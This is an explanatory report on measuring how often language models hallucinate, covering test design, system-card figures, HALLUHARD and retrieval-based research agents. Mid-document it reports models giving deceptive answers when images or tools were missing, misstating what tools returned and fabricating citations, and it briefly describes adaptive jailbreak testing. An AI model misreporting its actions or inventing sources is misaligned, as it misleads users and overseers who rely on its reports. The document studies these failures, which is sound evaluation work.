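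If the data include several answers to the same question, the software should sample questions rather than individual answers. Masimov and colleagues' 1,920 answers come from only 160 questions. Within each run, all four retrieval methods began with the same first answer, so an error in it could enter the data four times.

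## Choosing the questions: adversarial tests and everyday use

Resampling the questions shows how much a rate might change if the tester drew another set of the same kind, but not whether people ask that kind of question. A test on lighthouse trivia could have a tiny margin of error and still fail to predict how a chatbot handles recipes and tax forms.

Testers get questions in four main ways. They keep questions that a model has already failed, build traps such as questions about things that don't exist, press a model over several turns of conversation, or sample everyday traffic, the questions people ask a deployed system. A single wrong answer to a trap proves that a failure is possible. Testers can use any set of hard questions to rank models under difficult conditions, but they can measure how often users encounter errors only by sampling everyday traffic.

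### How the mix changes the rate

The overall error rate is the average of the error rates on each type of question, weighted by how common the type is:

overall rate = sum of (share of questions × error rate)

Suppose a model gets 0.5% of common questions wrong, 10% of obscure questions and 50% of trap questions. The table applies these rates to two hypothetical mixes of questions.

| Type of question | Error rate | Share of everyday mix | Adds to rate | Share of stress test | Adds to rate |
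|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45 points | 10% | 0.05 points |
| Obscure | 10% | 9% | 0.90 points | 40% | 4.00 points |
| Trap | 50% | 1% | 0.50 points | 50% | 25.00 points |
| Overall | | 100% | 1.85% | 100% | 29.05% |

The same model's error rate is almost 16 times as high on the stress test as on the everyday mix. Obscure questions make up 9% of the everyday mix and cause about half its errors, and traps make up 1% and cause more than a quarter. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on shares that are small and hard to measure. If traps made up 2% of everyday questions instead of 1%, and the share of common questions fell by one percentage point, the rate would rise from 1.85% to about 2.3%.

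The mix of questions can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model gets 1.5% of common questions wrong, 8% of obscure ones and 10% of traps. Its rate is about 2.2% on the everyday mix, slightly worse than the first model's, but only 8% on the stress test.

A company can use the formula by sorting a few hundred of its own logged questions into types and testing the model on each type. The estimate will be too high if the company takes the error rate for obscure questions from a benchmark that has removed its easier questions.

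### Questions that a model has already failed

SimpleQA's annotators kept a question only if at least one reply from OpenAI's models was wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) filtered part of TruthfulQA, their set of questions about popular misconceptions, in a similar way. Filtering keeps a test hard enough to tell good models apart, but it also makes the test unfair to the model whose wrong answers were used to choose the questions.

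Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of the same 1,000 questions, with 80 failures in common. On a test built from A's failures, A gets all 200 questions wrong and B gets 80 wrong, so their failure rates are 100% and 40%. A test built from B's failures reverses these rates, although both models fail equally often on the original 1,000 questions.

Real gaps are smaller, because a model's answers vary and A would get some of the questions right on a second attempt. They don't disappear, though, because A is more likely to fail a question it failed before than an average one. Pooling both models' failures gives 320 questions, and each model gets 62.5% of them wrong. The pooled set is fair for comparing A with B, but not for comparing either with other models. A third model that also failed 200 of the original questions, and shared 80 failures with each of the others, would get at most 50% of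 the pooled set wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this effect in a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Two of those models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because of how it obtained the prompts.

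By the same reasoning, SimpleQA probably makes OpenAI's models of that period look somewhat worse than Anthropic's or Google's, though it is unclear by how much.

Testers can avoid the problem by choosing questions without regard to any model's errors. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long conversations, bases half its research questions on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000. Citation counts are a rough guide to obscurity, but they don't depend on which model failed. If testers have to select questions that models got wrong, they can use models that won't be in the ranking.

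### False premises and missing information

The question "In what year did the second lighthouse at Tarn Head open?" is a trap, because Tarn Head has only one lighthouse. Any year is wrong, so grading is easy and a lucky guess is impossible. But the tester must be certain that the second lighthouse doesn't exist. One HALLUHARD question asks who the municipal archivist of Port-Lys was in 1564, and Fan and colleagues describe the detail as "extremely obscure or fabricated". A reply that gives a name is hard to grade if the grader doesn't know whether the detail is obscure or fabricated.

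Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put invented details into clinical prompts. In their paper's title, they call language models "highly vulnerable" to this kind of attack. They also tried setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks words, to zero. Fan and colleagues report that this did not significantly reduce hallucinations. They found much the same on their own test, where Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 60.0% at a temperature of zero and 59.6% at a temperature of one. This suggests that the model often gives the false answer the highest probability, and that most of these errors don't come from chance in picking words.

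A doctor's notes might well contain a misspelled or non-existent test, so the clinical trap resembles something that could happen in a hospital. But the result can't show how often it happens, because that depends on how many real notes contain such mistakes, which someone would have to measure separately.

Anthropic tests its models on questions with false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the company's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these numbers aren't comparable with the ones it published for earlier models. They are useful for ranking the three models, but they don't mean that a fifth of Mythos Preview's ordinary answers contain a falsehood.

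Another kind of adversarial test removes something the model needs. OpenAI asked questions about images without supplying them, and set tasks that needed web browsing while the browsing tool was broken. Its older reasoning model, o3, gave a deceptive response to 87% of the missing-image questions and 61% of the broken-tool tasks. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 9% and 11%.

However, OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing inputs and disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The improvement shows that a developer can train a model to handle a known trap, but it is weaker evidence that the model will handle unfamiliar ones. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set that includes unanswerable questions, where gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should abstain, compared with 44% for o3.

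### Invented items and obscure real ones

Fan and colleagues tested whether a model that makes things up about obscure subjects does even worse on invented ones, using 350 short questions in seven sets of 50. Two sets were about artworks, one with real works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and the other with invented works. Two more were about research papers, one with real papers that had fewer than 50 citations and the other with invented titles. The real and invented items shared the same question templates, such as a request for a work's dimensions or a paper's authors. The last three sets covered geography, history and science, with questions such as the official elevation of Mount Everbriar, which doesn't exist.

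Models abstained more often on the invented artworks and papers than on the obscure real ones, a gap Fan and colleagues describe as pronounced. The subject seemed to make little difference. With only 50 questions in a set, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between sets could be due to chance.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain no consistent information about an invented painting, but often contain a little about an obscure real one. The model then has some chance of guessing correctly about the real one, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing have favoured guessing. The explanation is plausible, and Bang and colleagues' tests with invented names also suggested that models can recognise things that don't exist. But Fan and colleagues' experiment didn't test the explanation directly, and models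 might also recognise invented titles because they sound slightly odd.

A good score on trap questions, which ask about things that don't exist, is poor evidence that a model is reliable on obscure facts. A model might correctly say that Tarn Head has no second lighthouse and then give the wrong opening date for the real one. In ordinary use, questions about obscure real things are probably more common than trap questions.

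With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often, especially on obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models abstained less often. Models abstained far more on these short questions than in the long answers that make up the main HALLUHARD test, so a model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a paper's authors may still invent a paper in a long answer.

### Pressing over several turns

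People often ask follow-up questions, and the earlier answer then becomes part of what the model reads. The main HALLUHARD test simulates this with a second language model, which plays the user by reading the conversation so far and writing a natural follow-up. Each conversation has three turns.

On legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they often saw the same incorrect reference reappear. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers (20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Since most incorrect references weren't repeated, exact repetition can explain only part of the rise.

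On coding tasks, the rate fell in later turns instead. Those conversations started with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up. A change in the rate between turns can come from a change in the type of question, as the weighting formula predicts. To separate the effect of question type from the effect of earlier turns, a tester could also ask the follow-up questions in new conversations and compare the answers.

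The simulated users in HALLUHARD are polite and curious, but testers can also apply pressure. MASK, as hugobowne describes it, measures whether a model under pressure will assert things it believes to be false. In some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an attacking program adjusts its next attempt based on each reply, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

With this kind of scoring, the failure rate depends on how many times the attacker tries. If a model fails 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. An attacker who learns from each reply will probably do better. A tester who uses this method for hallucinations should report the number of attempts with the rate. The result shows what a determined person can get the model to say, which matters if people are likely to try, but most users ask once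 and accept the answer.

### Sampling everyday traffic

Of the figures on everyday use covered here, OpenAI's are the most detailed. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had each model use browsing to answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access then checked the answers for errors. OpenAI reported the following results.

| Model (August 2025) | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
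|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main (the faster model) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first row implies that gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer and roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Only about one answer in 21 contained a major error, so either most of the wrong claims were minor or they were concentrated in a few answers.

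This model's error rate on everyday questions was 4.5%, which is between its rates on two other tests. On requests for long accounts of well-documented subjects, at most 1% of its claims were wrong. On SimpleQA, without web access, OpenAI found that 40% of its answers were wrong. The tests use different units and graders, so the gaps are only a rough guide, but they show that a public benchmark can make a model look either better or worse than it is in everyday use.

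The grader is a weak point because its 75% agreement with people doesn't show how often it flags true claims by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 3% of true claims, those mistakes would account for most of the 4.5%.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, covers GPT-5.2 and uses a similar method. OpenAI describes the reasoning version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, as about equal to its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing on, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five subject areas:

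- business and marketing research
- finance and tax
- law and regulation
- academic essays
- current events and news

Aigazine, a news site, lists overall rates from the GPT-5.2 card.

| Model (December 2025) | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking is the model that OpenAI called gpt-5-thinking in August. Its rate per claim is a quarter of the August figure, but its rate per answer is 50% higher. The prompts, the grader or the definition of an error probably changed, because one of OpenAI's occasional post-launch updates is unlikely to have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions. Rates are therefore comparable only within a single system card.

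Without browsing, rates are higher. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) repeats figures that Mashable took from OpenAI, which are 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. These appear to be averages with browsing off, and it is unclear from the quoted figures whether they are rates per claim or per answer. GPT-5.1 does better than GPT-5 in these figures but worse in Aigazine's. If browsing explains the difference, turning it on changes the models' ranking as well as their rates.

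### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can't sample everyday traffic for a model it hasn't released. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a substitute that the company used to estimate how often the model would give unsafe or deceptive replies. OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, removed personal details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically.

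People's questions change over time, and a stored conversation doesn't preserve everything that the original model could see. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own old conversations. In theory, the rates should have matched those in the real traffic, but they didn't, and OpenAI concludes that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. This check is worth copying because it can measure the method's error before the new model is in use.

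Removing personal details may also cause errors. GPT-5.5 had a higher rate than GPT-5.4 in the "fabricated facts" category, but OpenAI suspects some of the flagged cases were false positives caused by the removal. For example, a grader might see a name in the reply that is no longer in the conversation and assume the model invented it.

OpenAI reports all these figures itself. It chooses the conversations, runs the grader and decides what to publish, and it can't simply give the conversations to outsiders because of privacy. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the highest score from any level of reasoning effort, and that level may not be the one most people use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the Astra system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

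Independent researchers usually have to work with substitutes for real traffic, such as the simulated users in HALLUHARD. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tests long answers to real-world queries about particular subjects. Fan and colleagues cite its finding that models hallucinate more about subjects without a Wikipedia page. Such tests can help estimate the error rates in the weighting formula, but the traffic shares have to come from someone who can see the traffic. Volunteers could donate their chats, though they may not ask typical questions.

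### Errors that users reported

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra cover only conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it expects error rates to be much higher in these conversations than in ordinary use.

Conversations that users flagged for an error are useful for checking whether a new model repeats it. OpenAI counts how many of Astra's answers contain any error and how many repeat the one the user reported. It says Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, particularly when the model does little reasoning.

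Some of that improvement may come from selection. thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the earlier card, that testing on existing failures should in theory give any new model a small advantage. These sets also include only errors that users noticed. People are likely to report a wrong capital city, but few would recognise a wrong opening date for Tarn Head.

Results on flagged conversations also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. Taken literally, the 23% figure is possible only if fewer than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI may instead have meant that there were 23% fewer wrong claims.

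Relative figures without a baseline have a similar problem. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claims that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. A fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% are both 50% reductions, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to a hospital.

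### When traps and traffic disagree

A model can improve in everyday use and get worse on an adversarial test. The GPT-5.2 system card gives an example with deception, which OpenAI defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This category is wider than hallucination because it includes false reports about what a tool returned, as well as fabricated facts and citations.

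| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Traffic of a kind that had drawn deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.2 was deceptive about a fifth as often as GPT-5.1 on everyday traffic, but more than twice as often on questions with a missing image and a strict answer format. OpenAI found that some of these prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 followed them instead of responding that there was no image. Those instructions can't fully explain the increase, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was flexible.

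The 1.6% figure is more useful to an ordinary ChatGPT user, but the 88.8% figure matters more to a company whose software submits photographs and requires a number in response, because one failed upload could produce a confident false reading.

Dividing a stress-test rate by a fixed number can give the wrong everyday rate, because the ratio between the two can change from one model to the next. OpenAI uses a fixed number in a test for gender bias in the same card, dividing the result by ten because it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. In the deception figures, the rate on the difficult traffic was 1.5 times the everyday rate for GPT-5.1 and 3.4 times for GPT-5.2. Applying GPT-5.1's ratio to GPT-5.2 would have predicted an everyday rate of 3.5%, more than twice the measured one.

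Averages over everyday questions, by contrast, can hide rare errors that do serious harm. Suppose one question in 1,000 asks for a drug dose and the model gets 5% of these wrong. These errors add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate, but a service that answers ten million questions a day would give 500 wrong doses a day. Separate rates for major errors and for particular subjects make such problems easier to see, but an average for all medical questions could still hide this one.

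A random sample of 1,000 everyday questions would contain only about one on doses, so stress tests are a more practical way to find errors on such rare topics. Once a tester has found an error, a sample of real traffic can show roughly how many people encounter the same situation. Multiplying that number by the model's error rate in that situation gives the number of people affected.

### How many answers a rare error takes

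A test with no failures doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of getting 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who finds no failures in 300 answers can't rule out a rate of about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, after n answers without a failure, the highest rate still consistent with the result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

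Measuring a rate takes many more answers than ruling one out.

| Error rate | Answers without a failure needed to rule out a higher rate | Answers needed to measure it to within a quarter of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 61,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 615,000 |

These numbers assume that the answers are independent and that the grader catches every error. If it catches only 85%, finding no failures in 300 answers is still consistent with a rate of about 1.2%. A tester comparing two accurate models needs about 4,700 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%.

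A tester who can check only a limited number of answers can get a more precise estimate by sampling each type of question separately. In the everyday mix from earlier, 1,000 answers drawn at random would give a rate of 1.85% with a margin of error of about 0.84 percentage points. If the tester instead checks 665 answers to common questions, 283 to obscure ones and 52 to traps, then combines the three rates with the weighting formula, the margin falls to about 0.59 points. Random sampling would need about 2,000 answers to reach the same margin.

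The gain depends on knowing the true share of each type and having a rough idea of the error rates in advance. Even then, the 665 common questions would produce only about three errors, so the estimate of their error rate would still be imprecise.

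## What search and retrieval do to the error rate

In the everyday mix above, obscure questions made up 9% of the total but caused about half the errors. Search should help most with those, because a model can look up facts it never learned. Some people think search has already solved the problem. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says language models no longer hallucinate.

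With search on, models fail about 5% of the questions on one test, but about half of a leading model's claims fail on another. The tests differ mainly in how much can still go wrong after a model finds the right page.

### One question, six steps

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web access, "When did the last keeper leave the lighthouse at Tarn Head, and why?" According to the harbour authority's history, he left in 1988, after engineers automated the light. The chatbot takes six steps to get from the question to a cited answer, and each step can remove one kind of error and add another.

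1. Deciding to search. A search replaces a guess with a lookup. But a model that is sure of a wrong year may answer from memory, in which case having the tool makes no difference.
2. Writing the query. A good query clears up vague wording, for example by adding "lighthouse" and "automated". A bad one drops a condition and brings up the last gamekeeper on the Tarn Head estate, or includes the model's own wrong guess, "1991", and so finds pages that repeat it.
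3. Ranking. The search engine orders the pages and the software passes on the top few. Good ranking puts the authority's history above a careless travel blog. Bad ranking does the reverse, or favours a 1985 leaflet that says the light still has a keeper.
4. Reading. With the text in the prompt, the model no longer depends on its memory of the date. It can still misread the text, for instance by taking 1986, when the automation work began, as the year the keeper left.
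5. Composing. Combining several pages lets the model correct one from another. It can also add something that none of them contains, such as that the keeper left in March.
6. Citing. A link lets the reader catch mistakes from the earlier steps. The model can also link to the wrong page, or cite the history for a detail that came from the blog.

Search directly repairs missing knowledge. It doesn't repair misreading or added details, and it brings in a new risk from poor and outdated sources. A simple formula shows how these combine. Let k be the share of questions for which the software retrieves a page with the right answer. Let m be how often the model still gets the answer wrong when it has such a page, and g how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't. Then

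error rate = k × m + (1 − k) × g

If k is 90%, m is 3% and g is 60%, the error rate is 8.7%. Raising k to 99% cuts it to about 3.6%. Even perfect retrieval can't get the rate below m, which is 3% here. Search therefore appears to remove nearly all errors on tests where m is tiny, but only some of them on tests where the model has to read a long document and write a page about it.

### Why SimpleQA is easy with browsing

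Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and GPT-4o Search Preview, an older OpenAI model built for searching, answers 90% correctly. Without search, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly in 2024. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the answer key is faulty, so GPT-5-thinking has only about two points left to gain, too few to distinguish between good searching models.

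The way OpenAI built the test explains the high scores. The annotators kept a question only if two people had found the same answer online and at least one OpenAI model had got it wrong. These rules select facts that are on the web but that models haven't learned reliably, and search can supply those facts. This design makes k in the formula close to 100%.

m, the error rate after finding the page, is also small. The answer is one name, date or number, so there is little to misread. A two-word reply has no room for extra details, and the grader doesn't check citations.

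Search also changes what a SimpleQA score means. A searching model will often find the same page the annotator used, and if that page is wrong, the grader will mark a false answer correct. If two reputable sites disagree, the model may pick the better one and be marked wrong. The 4.9% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a searching model is wrong, even on short questions.

### How HALLUHARD grades a cited answer

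Fan and colleagues released HALLUHARD in February 2026. They built it partly because models that can search had little room left to improve on tests like SimpleQA. It has 950 opening questions in four fields.

- Law (250). Most come from an earlier Stanford study of legal research tools. A language model wrote another 50 from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
- Research (250). GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023.
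- Medicine (250). GPT-5-mini wrote exam-style questions from public clinical guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues them in England.
- Coding (200). These cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir, and one asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job.

Each conversation has three turns, with a second language model as the user. Outside coding, every prompt includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text, which gives the grader something definite to check. This requirement also makes the task harder than ordinary question answering, particularly for a model without search, which has to produce references from memory.

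The grader extracts the claims that come with a citation. For each one, a planning model writes search queries and looks at five results at a time, for up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence. The software then opens the most promising pages and PDFs and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini reads these and checks for two kinds of failure. A *reference failure* means the cited source doesn't exist or the citation misidentifies it. A *content failure* means the source doesn't support the claim attributed to it. Either failure makes the claim a hallucination.

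One of their examples is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a correct citation of the SimpleQA paper. The claim passes the reference check but fails the content check, because SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time. Earlier graders such as SAFE read only the short extracts shown in search results, so they could easily miss an error like this.

Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to label about 120 claims from ten research answers. The table shows how often each automatic grader's labels matched the students' final labels.

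| Comparison | Reference verdict | Content verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD's grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HALLUHARD's grader did best on content, but it beat SAFE by only about seven claims, and the sample covers only research questions. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had a content failure rate of 29.5% on those questions. The true rate could be as low as about 17% if the grader's 12% disagreement consisted entirely of false alarms, or as high as about 42% if it consisted entirely of missed errors.

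For coding, the grader instead reads the whole answer, looks for packages, imports, functions or options that don't exist, and fails the answer if it finds even one.

### What search changed

To save money, Fan and colleagues graded up to five claims per answer and 100 conversations per field, except in coding, where they graded all 200 conversations. The maximum was 1,500 claims per model in each field other than coding. They ran two models both with and without search.

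| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 from memory | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking from memory | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by less than a third. Opus had the higher rate without search but the lower rate with it. A company that plans to give a model web access shouldn't choose the model based on results without search.

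The averages are hard to interpret because they combine a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per answer in coding. With coding excluded, search lowered Opus's hallucination rate from about 71% of claims to 31%, and GPT-5.2's from 61% to 46%. These models date from late 2025, so the rates probably don't describe current models, but the pattern of which errors search fixes is more durable.

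With search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law rose by two percentage points and Opus's rate in coding rose by three, but neither rise is convincing evidence of harm. With 1,500 claims per run, a difference of up to about 3.4 points could be due to chance even if every claim were independent, and clustering widens that margin. For coding, with 600 answers per run, the margin is about 5 points. The safer conclusion is that search produced no measurable gain in these two cases.

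Fan and colleagues don't explain them, but the steps suggest possible explanations. GPT-5.2 already had its second-lowest rate in law without search, so search may have had less missing knowledge to supply. The amount of reasoning mattered more. Without search, its legal rate was 46% with reasoning switched off, 29% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 26% at high. In coding, a model may not search at all. Fan and colleagues used each developer's default search settings, and nothing in particular prompts a model to look up a plausible function name it has written. GPT-5.2's rate in coding fell by half with search, so the information was evidently available.

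### Right source, wrong claim

The research questions show most clearly which errors search reduces. With search, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its content failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6%.

These rates overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything, so the grader normally marks both parts of the claim as failed. Adding the rates would count many claims twice. A claim is a hallucination if either part fails, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but attribute something to it that it doesn't support.

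| Research questions | Source missing or misidentified | Source correct, claim unsupported | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, both models nearly always cited a real source correctly. The share of GPT-5.2's claims in the middle column hardly changed, but many more of its claims had a correct source, and among those the share that failed fell from about 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

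With search, Opus's reference failures fell by 82% (32 percentage points) and its content failures by 65% (54 points). The Decoder writes that search mainly reduces reference errors and that Opus's content errors fell much less, which is true in proportion but not in percentage points. That description fits GPT-5.2 better than it fits Opus.

Some of Opus's larger gain may come from choosing pages that are easier to read. Fan and colleagues found that Claude models cited encyclopedic sources significantly more often, while GPT models more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links. A model that finds only a paper's title and abstract can write a perfect reference but doesn't have enough information to describe the results, so it fills in the details itself. For a student, an accurate summary of an encyclopedia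 article may be more useful than a garbled account of the original study, but a researcher checking a specific result needs the paper.

Fan and colleagues suggest a similar reason for content failures in general. Paper titles and function names appear across the web, while the details often appear only in the full text. A model can learn a title or name from its training data, or find it in search results, without reading what it refers to.

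### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy retrieval tools to reduce hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested GPT-4 and three commercial tools that search legal sources before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust the questions to suit the results, and reviewed the answers by hand.

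The Stanford definition counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or *misgrounded*, meaning that it falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. This definition is broader than HALLUHARD's. Suppose a tool accurately describes a real judgment but fails to detect that a higher court has since overruled it. The claim would pass HALLUHARD's grader, which checks it against the cited source. Under the Stanford definition, the answer is hallucinated if it presents the old rule as current law.

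Westlaw's tool accurately answered 42% of the questions and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. The remaining 58% of its responses may include incomplete answers and refusals as well as hallucinations.

The result is from 2024, and the products have presumably changed. It is still informative about the steps because these tools search legal material rather than the open web, so they are much less likely to retrieve a careless blog, and the cases they retrieve are real. They can still misread a judgment, rely on one that no longer applies, or stretch one to fit the question.

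HALLUHARD offers a rough update, since it took 200 of its legal questions from the Stanford study. On the legal set, Opus 4.5 with search failed on 33% of claims and GPT-5.2 on about 36%. These figures can't be compared directly with Stanford's, because HALLUHARD counted claims instead of answers and the models searched the open web. But they don't suggest that better models had solved the problem by the end of 2025.

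### Errors inside research agents

A *research agent* repeats the six steps many times, planning, searching, summarising what it found and planning again before it writes a report. A fault in the report could come from any round, and the finished text rarely shows which. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore graded the intermediate work of six agents as well as their reports.

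Zhan and colleagues chose hard tasks on purpose. They ran two open-source agents on a large pool of questions from existing tests and kept the 75 on which the agents hallucinated most. Neither agent was among the six being compared, so none of the six was unfairly tested on questions chosen for its own past failures. The researchers then made 25 more questions that have no answer by altering a detail, such as a date, in answerable ones.

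Software split each agent's summaries into claims and compared them with the pages the agent had retrieved. A claim counted as *fabricated* if no retrieved page supported it, and as *misattributed* if the cited page didn't support it but another retrieved page did. A separate check looked for conditions in the user's request that the agent had never acted on, such as "full-time" when the agent had searched only for "jobs".

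| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Conditions neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% |

For four of the agents, fabricated and misattributed claims add up to between 22% and 23%, but the split between the two differs. OpenAI's agent fabricated more and misattributed less than Perplexity's, so it would rank lower in a test that checks only whether some retrieved page supports a claim, and higher in one that checks only whether the right page is cited.

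A claim counts as "fabricated" here if the retrieved pages don't support it, even if it's a correct fact that the agent added from memory. Zhan and colleagues also had to reconstruct the agents' work from what the developers' websites displayed. If an agent read a page that the site didn't list, the software could have marked a supported claim as fabricated.

The agents also ignored much of the relevant material they had already found. The software sorted retrieved passages into groups with similar content and ranked the groups by relevance to the question. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. All six agents showed this preference for information that many passages repeat. In the Tarn Head example, an agent could pass over the harbour authority's date of 1988 in favour of 1991, which a dozen blogs had copied from each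 other.

Agents also drew mostly on what they found early. They tended to neglect relevant material more in later rounds, even when the retrieved pages became more relevant. This suggests that they had settled on an answer too soon, although later searches may sometimes only confirm what an agent already knows. If they did settle too soon, more searching would help little. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work, but under 2% of all steps were planned directly on an earlier hallucination.

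Fifty of the tasks had either a short answer or no answer, so they can show whether the agents gave up when they should have. Each agent had two attempts at each task and passed if either succeeded.

| Agent | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% |

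Qwen's and Salesforce's agents answered none of the answerable questions, which makes their apparent caution less impressive. Search makes it harder for a model to judge when to abstain. A model working from memory has to assess only its own uncertainty, while an agent that finds nothing must also work out whether the answer doesn't exist or its queries were bad. These agents were poor at telling the difference. With 25 questions of each kind, one question changes a rate by four percentage points, so only the large gaps in the table mean much.

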